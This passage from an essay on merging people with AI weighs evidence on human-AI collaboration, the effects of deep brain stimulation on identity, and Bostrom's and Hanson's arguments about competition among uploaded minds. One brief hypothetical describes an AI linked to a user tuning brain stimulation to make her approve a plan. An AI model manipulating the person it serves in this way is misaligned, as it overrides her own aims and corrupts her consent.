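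Most of those experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, but later studies with language models have found much the same problem. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent, hardly better than the 74 percent scored by those with ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group, so it also did much better than the doctors who used it.

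In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 1,300 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in ten medical scenarios. The language models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home.

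Some of the loss occurred when people left out symptoms, and some when the model mentioned the right condition but the user didn't choose it. The omitted symptoms may be the best evidence that a closer link could help, since an implant might pick up a detail that a person had noticed but failed to mention. An implant would be less useful for the second problem, because those users had already read the right diagnosis on the screen, and sending it to their brains faster would not have helped them recognize that it was right.

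People are also poor judges of how much they achieve with an AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved enormously since, so we can't infer much from the slowdown about programming now, but the misjudgement is more likely to last. Someone merged with an AI might believe she was contributing a great deal when she was mostly hindering it.

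### Where people are still ahead

METR, the evaluation group that ran the programming experiment, also tracks how AI compares with skilled people by measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

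At that pace, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Nobody knows whether the pace will hold, but it supports Scott Alexander's expectation that AI will no longer need human partners by the time people can merge with it.

These tasks have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier to train AI on them. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

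In late 2026, a person could still improve a strong AI's work, most plausibly by telling it which problems were worth solving and which of its ideas were good. Chess players lost a similar role, which was to choose what their engines should examine. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at hard-to-score tasks too. I don't expect people to keep this advantage for long, though judgement may take longer to automate than chess did because nobody has a reliable way to score it.

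### Performance and purpose

In all these experiments, people used AI through a screen, usually for a few hours at most. No experiment has tested what happens when someone spends years with a device that adapts to their brain, as the owner of an exocortex would. Such a person might learn to recognise the machine's mistakes the way a violinist hears a string going flat, or might come to trust it so completely that she stopped checking.

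The researchers also chose in advance how to measure success in the experiments, such as by whether a person correctly identified a fake review or won a game. This is a sensible way to test whether a person improves a machine's performance, but a merged mind would have no researcher to define success for it. If the goal is supposed to come from the person, her contribution can't be measured by how well she helps the machine reach someone else's goal.

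Suppose Marta plays chess with her seven-year-old grandson while an engine suggests moves through her implant. It finds a way to win his queen. She ignores it and leaves her king and rook where his knight can attack both at once. He stares at the board for a long time, sees the move, and shouts for his mother to come look. By any chess rating, Marta has made the engine's play much worse. The engine could have made the same move for her, but only if it had the information that she wanted him to find the attack.

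## What implants have done to people's aims and sense of self

Marta's wish to let her grandson win came from her, not from the engine, but some implants change what people want. The clearest evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, which US regulators first approved in the 1990s for tremor and Parkinson's disease. Doctors now also try it for psychiatric conditions.

Wires under the skin connect the electrodes to a battery-powered stimulator near the collarbone. The stimulator sends pulses into the brain, often more than a hundred times a second. In Parkinson's disease the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. It is also part of circuits that affect mood, so current that steadies a person's hands may change her mood too.

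### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient called Mr. B. He had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years, hoarding things and constantly seeking reassurance. In December 2006 surgeons put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region that helps the brain process rewards. With stimulation and, later, behavioural therapy, his symptom score on a standard scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

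Mr. B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had liked the Rolling Stones best, followed by the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About six months after an operation to implant brain stimulators, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else. He would walk up and down the room feeling like the hero of a film. But whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

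This is only one case, and nobody ran a blind test, in which Mr. B. wouldn't have known whether the current was on. Still, his taste for Cash came and went with the battery, which is good evidence that the stimulation caused it. How it did so is less clear. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the current may have changed how his brain responded to rhythm and to the tone of a voice. They also consider whether his new confidence drew him to songs that suited it. They doubt that listening to Cash was a new compulsion, because Mr. B. enjoyed the music and felt no anxiety when he couldn't listen to it.

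Mr. B. did not think the device had forced the new taste on him. He thought there was a Cash song for every emotion, and he didn't miss the Stones. Like Ines, the historian with the boredom implant, he was pleased with the result, but that is little evidence of whether his preferences had changed. Switching off the stimulator showed that they had, because his old taste returned at once, so it must have survived somewhere in his brain.

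### A man who was manic when he could move

*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* retells the case of another Dutch patient, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease, who faced a much harder problem. His stimulator let him move but made him permanently manic, and drugs did not control the mania. Turning it off calmed him but took away his mobility, so he had to choose between moving and being free of mania.

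His doctors did not think he could give informed consent while he was manic, so he had to make the decision while calm. A similar safeguard might have helped Henrik, who could have stored an unedited copy of himself and asked its permission. Here the doctors could bring back the earlier man by pressing a switch. But the calm man had a personal stake in the decision, since he was the one who would be stuck in bed, and he had to decide for a manic man whose wishes he might not share.

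Kraemer, who has written about the case, thinks the patient could have preferred the stimulated state because he felt authentic in it. This is speculation based on her interpretation, not on anything he is known to have said. If he did feel that way, the wishes he had when calm were not obviously more his own. The main reason to listen to him when he was calm is that he could then weigh the consequences of both lives.

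Doctors' judgements about competence can also be controversial. In *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, the journalist Christine Kenneally describes a woman who received an implant for depression in a trial that began in 2008. After the operation she felt detached from herself and became suicidal. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she refused because she thought it might still help her. They told her she was not competent to decide. Yet she sent long emails to Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania who studies people with implants, and they struck him as perfectly rational.

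### How common such changes are

Journals publish cases like these because they are unusual. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites an estimate that 4 percent of people develop hypomania, a milder form of mania, after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, describes patients who became euphoric, slept badly and talked fast. A few gambled or drove dangerously. These symptoms mostly arose when electrodes were in the lower, inner part of the nucleus, and doctors could relieve them by turning down the current or using a contact higher up.

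Kenneally reports a 2006 French study in which 65 percent of patients had a breakdown in their marriage or relationship within two years of an implant, and 64 percent wanted to leave their careers. One patient said he felt like an electronic doll. These figures are alarming, but they don't show that the electrical stimulation changed how patients felt about their partners. Gilbert suspected that some couples had built their relationship around the illness. If a wife has dressed and fed her husband for ten years, either of them may want a different marriage once he can dress himself.

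Gilbert and several colleagues later questioned whether there was enough evidence to say that deep brain stimulation causes personality change at all. They thought ethicists had concluded too much from too little data. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues partly agreed, but replied that the trials Gilbert wanted might not settle whether the stimulation causes such changes directly. One difficulty is that a trial comparing group averages can miss individual changes, for example if the stimulation makes one patient reckless and another timid.

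The existing studies don't agree on the direction of any personality change. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the research and complained of a lack of randomised trials. Their *Corrigendum* (2023) lists four studies of novelty-seeking, the taste for new and exciting things. Two found no change, one found some sign of a fall, and one found some sign of a rise.

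The most useful study here is *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), which followed 49 people with Parkinson's disease. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour or kindness. They marked on a line how strongly they showed each one, and did so again six and twelve months after the operation. Someone close to them, usually a husband or wife, rated them separately.

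On average the ratings rose. Merner and colleagues counted a change as meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Of the 49 patients, 23 had gained in at least one characteristic they valued and four had lost. Their partners' ratings showed gains in 21 patients and losses in four. Four patients is 8 percent of the group, but with so few people the true rate could easily be between about 2 and 20 percent.

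The study also has a little evidence on regard for others. Five patients rated themselves as more loving, kind or generous than before, and none as less so. Their partners reported five gains and one loss. These ratings differ from the indifference to ordinary people that Warwick expects of cyborgs, but he was writing about devices that take people well beyond normal abilities, and these patients were trying to regain normal abilities.

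Merner and colleagues' method is good at detecting the loss of something a patient already valued, but it would probably miss a new desire. Had Mr. B. taken part, he might have listed his honesty and patience, kept both, and been counted as unchanged despite his new desire to buy Johnny Cash records. The study is therefore only partly reassuring to someone who worries that a merged mind would acquire strange new aims.

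### Separating the current from the illness and the drugs

Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it both affect personality. Many of the drugs increase the action of dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses in movement and reward, and some patients who take them start gambling or become hypersexual. Doctors usually reduce these drugs after implanting electrodes, so if a patient then stops gambling, the cause may be the smaller dose rather than the electrodes.

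Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease*, found that diagnosed impulse-control disorders became less common after surgery in most studies. Experiments that tested the same patients with the stimulator on and then off, to rule out the effect of medication, gave more mixed results. These experiments isolate the effect of the current well, but they can only detect effects that appear and disappear quickly, so they would miss a gradual change such as a patient becoming bolder over three years.

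Another approach is to compare patients with and without electrodes. In *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, Arten and Hamdan (2025) gave a personality questionnaire to 23 people with Parkinson's disease who had stimulation, 23 who took only drugs, and 23 healthy people. Both groups of patients were less agreeable and less conscientious than the healthy group, which suggests that the illness or the drugs were the cause. Extraversion was the only trait that set the stimulation group apart, with an average score of 23, compared with 27.6 for patients on drugs alone and 29.8 for healthy people.

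The electrodes may not have caused even that difference. The people with stimulators had been ill for 17 years on average, about twice as long as those on drugs alone, and nobody had tested either group before treatment.

*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 people who had stimulators with 15 who had a pump that delivers a dopamine drug into the gut. The patients and their relatives described from memory what had changed. Twelve of the 17 with stimulators thought they had become less outgoing. But ten of the 15 with pumps, who had received no brain stimulation, thought they had become less conscientious, and 11 of their relatives found them more anxious or emotionally unstable.

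Patients with stimulators also disagreed with their families about whether they had become more agreeable. Eight patients thought they had, while relatives tended to report the opposite. Both patients and relatives can misremember, and an exhausted relative may not judge fairly. The disagreement is still a reason not to rely on a merged person's own account of whether she is as considerate as she used to be.

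This research suggests that stimulation can change moods and occasionally preferences, but most patients seem to keep the characteristics they care about. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, a review from December 2025, similarly describes changes in personality and identity as uncommon and usually mild and temporary. In psychiatric treatment some change may be the goal, as Pugh (2020) notes in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*. Mr. B.'s treatment, for example, was meant to relieve his fears.

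These cases show that a device can change what a person wants without her objecting, but we can't tell from them how often a superintelligence merged with a person would do so, or how far it would go. A stimulator has no aims. Its effects on what people want are accidents of where the current spreads, and doctors can usually correct them. It can't detect that its owner has become easier to persuade, or adjust its pulses to make her approve of a plan, as the AI connected to Tomas might.

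### Rita Leggett's warning light

An implant can also change someone without stimulating her brain. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, never knew when her next seizure would come. She had once fallen down stairs and woken days later in hospital with a broken jaw. In November 2010, when she was 49, a surgeon in Melbourne laid a strip with 16 electrodes across the surface of her brain. She was one of 15 people to receive an experimental device from NeuroVista, a Seattle company.

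The electrodes recorded her brain activity, and computers learned the patterns that came before her seizures. When a seizure was likely, a unit she carried showed a red light about 15 minutes in advance. The first warning came while she was at the hairdresser, and she got home to bed in time. After that she took medication whenever she saw the light, and the seizures stopped.

Leggett told Kenneally that she and the device "became one". She had never before had a self she could trust. She tried online dating, met a man and married him. The implant gave her 15 minutes' notice, which made a different life seem possible, but it did not directly give her any of these wishes. A teenager who gets a driving licence similarly starts wanting to visit places she had never thought about. A device that gave someone the resources of a superintelligence could change her aims far more, even if it never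 altered her motives directly.

Other people with the same device felt differently. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15. Four felt more confident or more in control. One ignored the warnings and carried on as usual. Another said the device made her feel she had no control, and she became depressed.

Hannah Galvin, whom Kenneally also interviewed, joined the trial at 22. She had dealt with her epilepsy mostly by refusing to think about it. Her warning light flashed constantly because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She felt as though there were somebody else in her head, became depressed, and was greatly relieved when surgeons took the device out.

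One woman felt that the implant had become her, while another felt that it was an intruder, though it did the same job for both. Gilbert and colleagues think the difference depends partly on how people saw themselves beforehand. For *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues separately interviewed 17 people who had deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Those who had felt most alienated by their illness before surgery tended to feel most estranged from themselves afterwards. This is only a hint from a small sample, but it suggests that building the machine well would not be enough to guarantee a comfortable merger.

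### When the company closes

In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that NeuroVista had run out of money. The company had spent $70 million and could not find new investors. The device was working as well as ever, but if the battery failed, a wire broke or the wound became infected, no company would be there to help. Leggett's husband asked whether he could do anything to let her keep it. The doctors let her have it for as long as they could. When surgeons removed it, she felt she had left part of herself behind.

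For *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed one participant in the trial over six years and found lasting trauma after the device was removed. They suggest that removing such a device may violate a patient's rights. In a passage about Leggett quoted in *A brain implant changed her life*, they say that the company had created a new person, and that when the device came out "that person was terminated".

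That seems too strong. Leggett lost confidence and a way of living, but she remembered both, and few accounts of personal identity imply that anyone died. She also still knows from using the device what the minutes before a seizure feel like, so she takes a pill when she gets a "flip-floppy" feeling. By the time Kenneally visited her in 2020, she was free of seizures. She still wept when she talked about the implant, and said she would love to have another.

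NeuroVista did not want to harm Leggett, but its investors wanted a return and she wanted to keep her device, and these interests happened to coincide for three years. Anyone who merged with a commercial system would depend on a similar coincidence, probably for much longer, and would have more at stake. Leggett lost only a source of warnings, whereas a person who had done half her remembering and planning on a company's computers for twenty years could lose that half if the company went bankrupt or raised its prices.

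Some patients who still have their implants already worry about losing the treatment. Neurotech Reports describes a talk by Ellis, who recovered from severe depression after a year of deep brain stimulation. She relies on it completely. "There will be no going off grid for me," she said, and she fears that she may one day be unable to get a new battery.

*The ethics of explantation* argues that if an implant does a job in someone's body, she has a strong right to keep it, much like her right to her own organs, even if she received it in a trial. That right would stop a company from demanding its hardware back. It would not have helped Leggett much, because her implant, unlike an organ, also needed somebody to maintain it. To protect people like her, governments would have to make companies set aside money for future repairs or publish enough of the design for someone else to take over. *Ethical,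 legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of the research on removing implants, finds growing agreement among scholars that existing laws may not deal adequately with the risks.

### Whose words they are

People who use the newer brain-computer interfaces mostly talk about regaining independence. The speech study's participant spent 22 months helping to redesign his software, and *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface for a Speech and Cursor Brain-Computer Interface* (2026) credits that flexibility with making him more independent at home. Noland Arbaugh says of his cursor that "it would move where I wanted it to". An essay republished by Madan raises the question of whether Arbaugh or the implant moved the chess piece. With a cursor, it seems fairly clear that Arbaugh did, because he picks the square, sees at once whether the piece has gone there,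 and can say so if it hasn't.

Michigan Public's *These brain implants speak your mind* (2025) describes a study that confirmed fears that a speech implant might pick up private words. Doctrow, summarising the same work for the US National Institutes of Health, writes that the researchers also found ways to prevent this without making the device less accurate. Words that leaked out would still be the user's own, but she would not have decided to say them.

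A language model can cause the opposite problem, in which the user decides to say something she did not compose. The man in the speech study can check the model's output against a sentence he already has in mind. If a model completed or rephrased his sentences, he would often be judging instead whether the result was good enough.

Suppose Gwen, who is paralysed, wants to tell her brother that his new boat looks boxy and ugly. After three words, the program suggests "Your new boat looks lovely, and so roomy!" She is tired and correcting it would take a minute, so she lets the program speak the sentence. She approved it, but it isn't what she thinks, and her brother now believes she likes the boat.

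Researchers do not seem to have tested how often this happens to people with implants, or whether they come to regard such sentences as their own. They could find out by having users write with and without suggestions, then asking them a week later which sentences they had meant. This would be worth doing soon because these systems learn from their users. If Gwen's program trained on sentences she had accepted but not meant, it would suggest more polite, admiring sentences about boats, and she would have to work harder each time to write something rude about them.

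## Whether competition would remove human traits from uploaded minds

An implant changes one person at a time, and a doctor can often switch it off, but competition among uploads could change a whole population without altering anyone in it, because minds with some traits would leave more copies than others. Moravec's upload removed parts of its own mind to pay its bills. Even if every upload refused to do that, those that were cheapest to run or most eager to copy themselves could still come to make up almost the entire population.

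### How fast uploads could multiply

People reproduce too slowly for such changes to show within a lifetime. A couple can have about one child a year, the child takes some fifteen years to mature, and most couples want far fewer children than they could have. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, have averaged about nine children per woman. If all their descendants also rejected it, they would outnumber everyone else, but only after many generations.

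An upload could produce a fully trained adult copy almost at once. Bostrom (2004) estimates in *The Future of Human Evolution* that the number of uploads could double in days or less. If it doubled every three days, and factories could build enough computers, a thousand uploads would become a million in a month and a billion in two months.

Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, and Bostrom argues that no economy could grow faster than a population of uploads who were free to copy themselves. He calculates that even if people spread through space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only about as fast as the square of the time elapsed, while the population grew exponentially. A government that guaranteed every new copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall until uploads could rarely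 afford to make another copy.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) had already worked out how this might happen in a labour market. He imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer and is willing to have a copy made if she thinks its life would be worth living. While lawyers' wages are high, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She therefore keeps agreeing to copies until wages drop to the lowest level she would accept for one. Other lawyers may refuse to copy themselves, but their wages fall too. Even if only a few uploads think as she does, a large fraction of all contract lawyers could end up being copies of the one who would work for the lowest wage.

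Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of uploads, or "ems". He expects almost all wages to be within about four times the cost of running an em by the time a thousand people have had their brains scanned to compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to the ems' minds.

### A trait that costs 1 percent

When incomes are that low, small differences in spending matter. Suppose half of a population of uploads sing in choirs. Singing takes time they could spend earning money to copy themselves, so in each generation the singers multiply only 99 percent as much as the others. After *n* generations there are 0.99ⁿ singers for every non-singer, so singers make up 0.99ⁿ/(1 + 0.99ⁿ) of the population. Their share falls to about 27 percent after 100 generations and below 1 percent after about 460.

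The fall to 27 percent would take 2,500 years with human generations of 25 years, but only ten months for uploads that copied themselves every three days.

Nobody in this example has given up singing, and the number of singers may still grow. If the others double in each generation, the singers multiply by 1.98. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A kind of mind can lose its resources and die out, or it can survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and wealth shrinks. He thinks the second outcome would also be a disaster, because other minds would use resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. That may be true of the universe as a whole, but an upload who mainly wanted her own choir to continue would have much less reason to object.

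The calculation assumes that copies inherit the taste for singing, that singers never lose it, and that the disadvantage of singing stays at 1 percent. That disadvantage would change if, say, choirs helped their members find work or a government taxed non-singers. The calculation also assumes that non-singers never take up singing, and the result depends heavily on this. If one in 200 of them joined a choir in each generation and no singer left, two groups of equal size would stay equal forever, because the recruits would offset the singers' slower growth.

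A trait that puts uploaded minds at a mild competitive disadvantage could still survive if people keep rediscovering it. It would be in more danger if nobody could recover it, or if nobody noticed it was missing.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Competition could remove consciousness from uploaded minds. In the first of Bostrom's scenarios, engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload can then buy time on an arithmetic module to do its accounts, instead of knowing arithmetic, and hire a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it pays an executive module to examine its goals and make its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

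By the end of Bostrom's scenario, the economy consists of modules and networks of modules, some far cleverer than anything alive today and possibly none of them conscious. Bostrom compares them to companies and nations, which most people value only for the sake of the human beings in them. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological people, as long as the machines can have experiences. Here they can't, so the society is rich and technologically advanced, but "there would be nobody there to benefit from it".

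The scenario requires that unconscious modules could do all the work that conscious minds do now, and nobody knows whether they could. A module able to run someone's whole life might well be conscious, particularly if functionalists are right that consciousness depends on how a system is organised. But an employer would have no reason to check whether the module was conscious, since it would be paying for the module's decisions.

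In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds remain conscious but lose everything they enjoy for its own sake, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting. People like these things because liking them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it might not help uploads. The most successful minds might be the ones that worked without a break on drab, repetitive tasks, such as "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

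Bostrom argues that if competition favoured either of these outcomes by default, people could avoid it only by taking control of their own evolution. He does not predict either outcome, and he sees no strong reason to think that competition would or would not favour them. He disputes the belief that because evolution has led from microbes to people who write poetry, it will continue to lead somewhere good. Much of that progress may have been luck, and observers would exist only on a planet where the luck held.

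### Hanson's hard-working uploads

Hanson thinks wages would fall almost as far as they could, but he expects uploads to remain recognisably human. People could copy a brain by modelling its small parts without understanding how the whole works, just as a programmer can move software to a new computer without understanding it. They could then make only limited adjustments to the copy. Uploads might have less interest in art, sex or raising children, but Hanson thinks they would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. He expects the most deeply embedded features of the mind to last longest, including those that support social life and those shared with most other mammals.

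A typical em in his book is a copy of one of about a thousand exceptionally productive people. It has the experience of someone aged 50 or more and works perhaps 12 hours a day. Competition removes luxuries that don't pay for themselves, but ems keep the rest and recreation that make them better workers. They spend their free time in very beautiful and comfortable virtual surroundings, which cost little to provide.

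Hanson argues that such lives would be worth living. Ems need not suffer hunger, illness, grime or physical pain. Poverty would not carry its current stigma, since nearly everyone would be poor. Productive people also tend to be happier, so an economy that copied the most productive people would contain an enormous number of minds that were glad to exist. He accepts that many readers will find this future repellent, but asks them to consider an em's point of view before rejecting it.

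The economist Bryan Caplan, in a review for Econlib (2016), doubts that these workers would be so human. He thinks employers would choose to copy the most robot-like people they could find, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He also asks why employers would not use pain to motivate ems. Hanson answers that employers hardly ever use pain in advanced industrial jobs today, which suggests that it doesn't work very well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if employers used it. He thinks the fear of execution powerfully motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit.

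Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), worries more about how employers could adjust uploaded minds. Stimulant drugs already help people concentrate, and an upload has no heart or liver for them to damage. An employer could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to the right part of the brain so that workers' minds never wandered. It could also control their reward centres so that they delighted in whatever task they had. If 99 percent of people found this horrifying, the employer could copy the other 1 percent. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such workers and an economy with no people at all, only machines trading with one another.

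That goes a little too far, because a worker who delights in her task can at least be happy. But her happiness, like Mr. B.'s delight in Johnny Cash, would be little evidence of whether her old aims had survived. Hanson's ems are better off than she is if they keep their friendships and leisure, and they are very different from the joyless workers in Bostrom's scenario.

Uploads might not keep their human traits for long, however. Hanson expects them to stay human mainly because nobody would understand brains well enough to redesign them. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end once people could modify minds substantially or split parts off from them. Bostrom's uploads could start hiring modules at the same point. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two by the calendar, though fast uploads would experience it as thousands of years. His future could therefore be an early stage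 of Bostrom's.

Hanson also assumes that uploads arrive well before AI can do most human work, which looks unlikely in late 2026. If AI came first, uploads would have to compete from the start with systems that might not need time off. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explores how AI could push down human wages, as cheap copies do in Hanson's account.

### Copies that accept deletion

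Most living things try to stay alive, but competition among uploads might favour those that don't mind being deleted. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) points out that employers could gain a lot from such uploads. Suppose Piotr, an uploaded translator, does his best work at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep. His employer saves his mind in that state, runs a new copy for each short job, and deletes the copy when the job is done. Every client then gets Piotr at his best, and the employer doesn't pay for the time he would spend asleep. Shulman thinks this could make uploads several times as productive at any task that takes less than about an hour.

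Alexander describes a kinder version. One upload takes a holiday every day, and each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday, although 99.9 percent of the company's uploads are working at any moment.

Arrangements that depend on deleting copies do not work if the copies object. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some uploads would regard deletion as hardly worse than getting drunk and forgetting a party, since they would lose only their memories since they were last copied. He expected those uploads to multiply at the expense of uploads that saw deletion as death.

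Shulman goes further and argues that selection would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A superorganism could try out different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best copy and delete the rest. It could also stay united by replacing its members before they had time to change their minds. In a war, it might accept losses that no society of individuals would, because it could replace its dead with new copies. For example, it might launch a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but kill 90 percent of the attackers.

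Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights and contracts could provide most of these benefits more efficiently. Before being copied, an em could agree that each copy's life would end when that copy could no longer earn enough to support itself. He also argues that shared values are hard to maintain, as they are in human organisations, which inspire more loyalty in a small team than across a nation. Copies that learn different jobs grow apart, and it may be hard to combine what they have learned in one mind. A group that kept returning to a single saved version would therefore be slow to innovate.

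This is a good reason to doubt that superorganisms would grow to cover the world, but it does not protect Piotr's copies. Most ems in Hanson's book end after a short task, so he and Shulman both expect selection to weaken the wish to go on living. Whether that is a terrible loss depends partly on what makes someone the same person. If Parfit is right, a copy that ends after an hour loses little as long as another Piotr continues. But if each copy is a separate person, the economy would be ending millions of lives every day, and selection would have favored people who did not mind dying.

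### Why some human traits might last

Bostrom considers several reasons why competition might leave minds as they are. One is that a mind's arithmetic, language and executive modules might have to fit one another, so that parts from different minds would work badly together. The most productive arrangement could then be roughly the size and structure of a human mind. Bostrom can't rule this out but sees no strong reason to rely on it, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Even if the human design is also best for uploads, they could keep all their faculties and still have no time for hobbies or rest.

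Art and play might also survive because they show off qualities that are hard to see directly. A peacock's enormous tail shows that he is healthy enough to carry it, and a good joke suggests an agile mind. Uploads might keep joking and dancing to impress employers, allies or one another.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that showing off would preserve valuable human traits in uploads. Many displays evolved to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. Uploads could also prove their qualities by having an auditor inspect their minds and certify the findings, just as a bank checks a borrower's accounts and ignores his Rolex. Finally, some displays aren't worth preserving, such as gang members fighting to look tough, or Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competing by destroying their own wealth in public. Hanson expects uploads to show off less than people do now,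 because they would be poorer and know one another better, but he doesn't expect them to stop.

People with savings might escape the competition, because someone living on investments doesn't have to match anybody's wages. Hanson thinks that people who had not uploaded couldn't earn a living, but would own much of the capital when the upload economy began and could retire on it. If that economy doubled every month, their investments might grow nearly as fast. Hanson calls these people marginal, which Caplan finds odd because they would be extremely rich. An upload with enough capital could also live on its investments, and spend as much time as it liked on activities such as choir practice.

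This depends on the owners keeping their property. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing it. Because ems live so fast, he puts the risk over one human year, or roughly 100 generations, at about 40 percent. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

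He is hopeful because ems would retire too. An em that helped rob human pensioners would weaken the laws protecting its own savings. That is a sensible reason for restraint, and Caplan's figure would be too high if each peaceful generation made the next less likely to steal. But wealth protects only people who have some before wages collapse, which leaves out much of the world's population.

### Controlling who multiplies

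Laws could change which traits competition favours. In the example of the choirs, a tax that slowed the non-singers' growth by 1 percent would stop the singers' decline. Bostrom considers banning the hiring of outside modules but thinks this would be too wasteful, because the modules would be very productive. He would rather tax their use and subsidise minds that are conscious and enjoy their lives. Hanson likewise preferred taxing copies to forbidding them, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out.

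Stopping harmful new types of mind from appearing would not be enough to preserve human traits, because some people alive today would happily give up all their leisure to have more copies of themselves. Uploads could check each copy for errors, but minds also change as they learn. Bostrom thinks that preventing every such change would require a society in which nobody could experiment or grow, and he doesn't want that either.

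A country acting alone could not protect its uploads for long. Suppose its taxes and concerts slow its growth, so that its economy doubles every five weeks instead of every four. After a year, a neighbour that started at the same size and kept doubling every four weeks would have an economy about six times as large. Selection would then act among countries rather than among uploads, because the neighbour might take over or the country might abandon its concerts to keep up.

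Bostrom concludes that if competition would lead to a terrible outcome by default, only a "singleton" could prevent it. This is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, strong enough to control which kinds of mind multiply. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a lasting alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforced. Because it would have no rivals, it could support minds that were not as productive as possible. It could also leave its citizens alone most of the time and step in only when some development threatened the arrangement.

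Arrangements less drastic than a world government might be enough. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests strong cooperation among independent powers, or weapons that favour defence so heavily that a country could ignore its more efficient neighbours. Assadi's example of cooperation is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. To prevent overfishing, they divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. The fishers kept watch on one another, so no outside authority had to enforce the system.

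A million unlicensed uploads in a rival's data centre would be harder to detect than a rival's boat in a fishing spot. Hanson thinks limiting copying worldwide would take strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage. Shulman suggests that countries that distrust each other could send joint teams of uploaded inspectors into one another's territory and regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that they could report violations without carrying home other secrets.

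Assadi doubts that people could stop competitive pressure without at least one of the three conditions. If someone gave each condition a 60 percent chance, assuming the ones before it had failed, the chance that all three failed and competition determined the future would be 6.4 percent. Assadi says almost nobody would have chosen such a future, but does not claim it would have to be bad.

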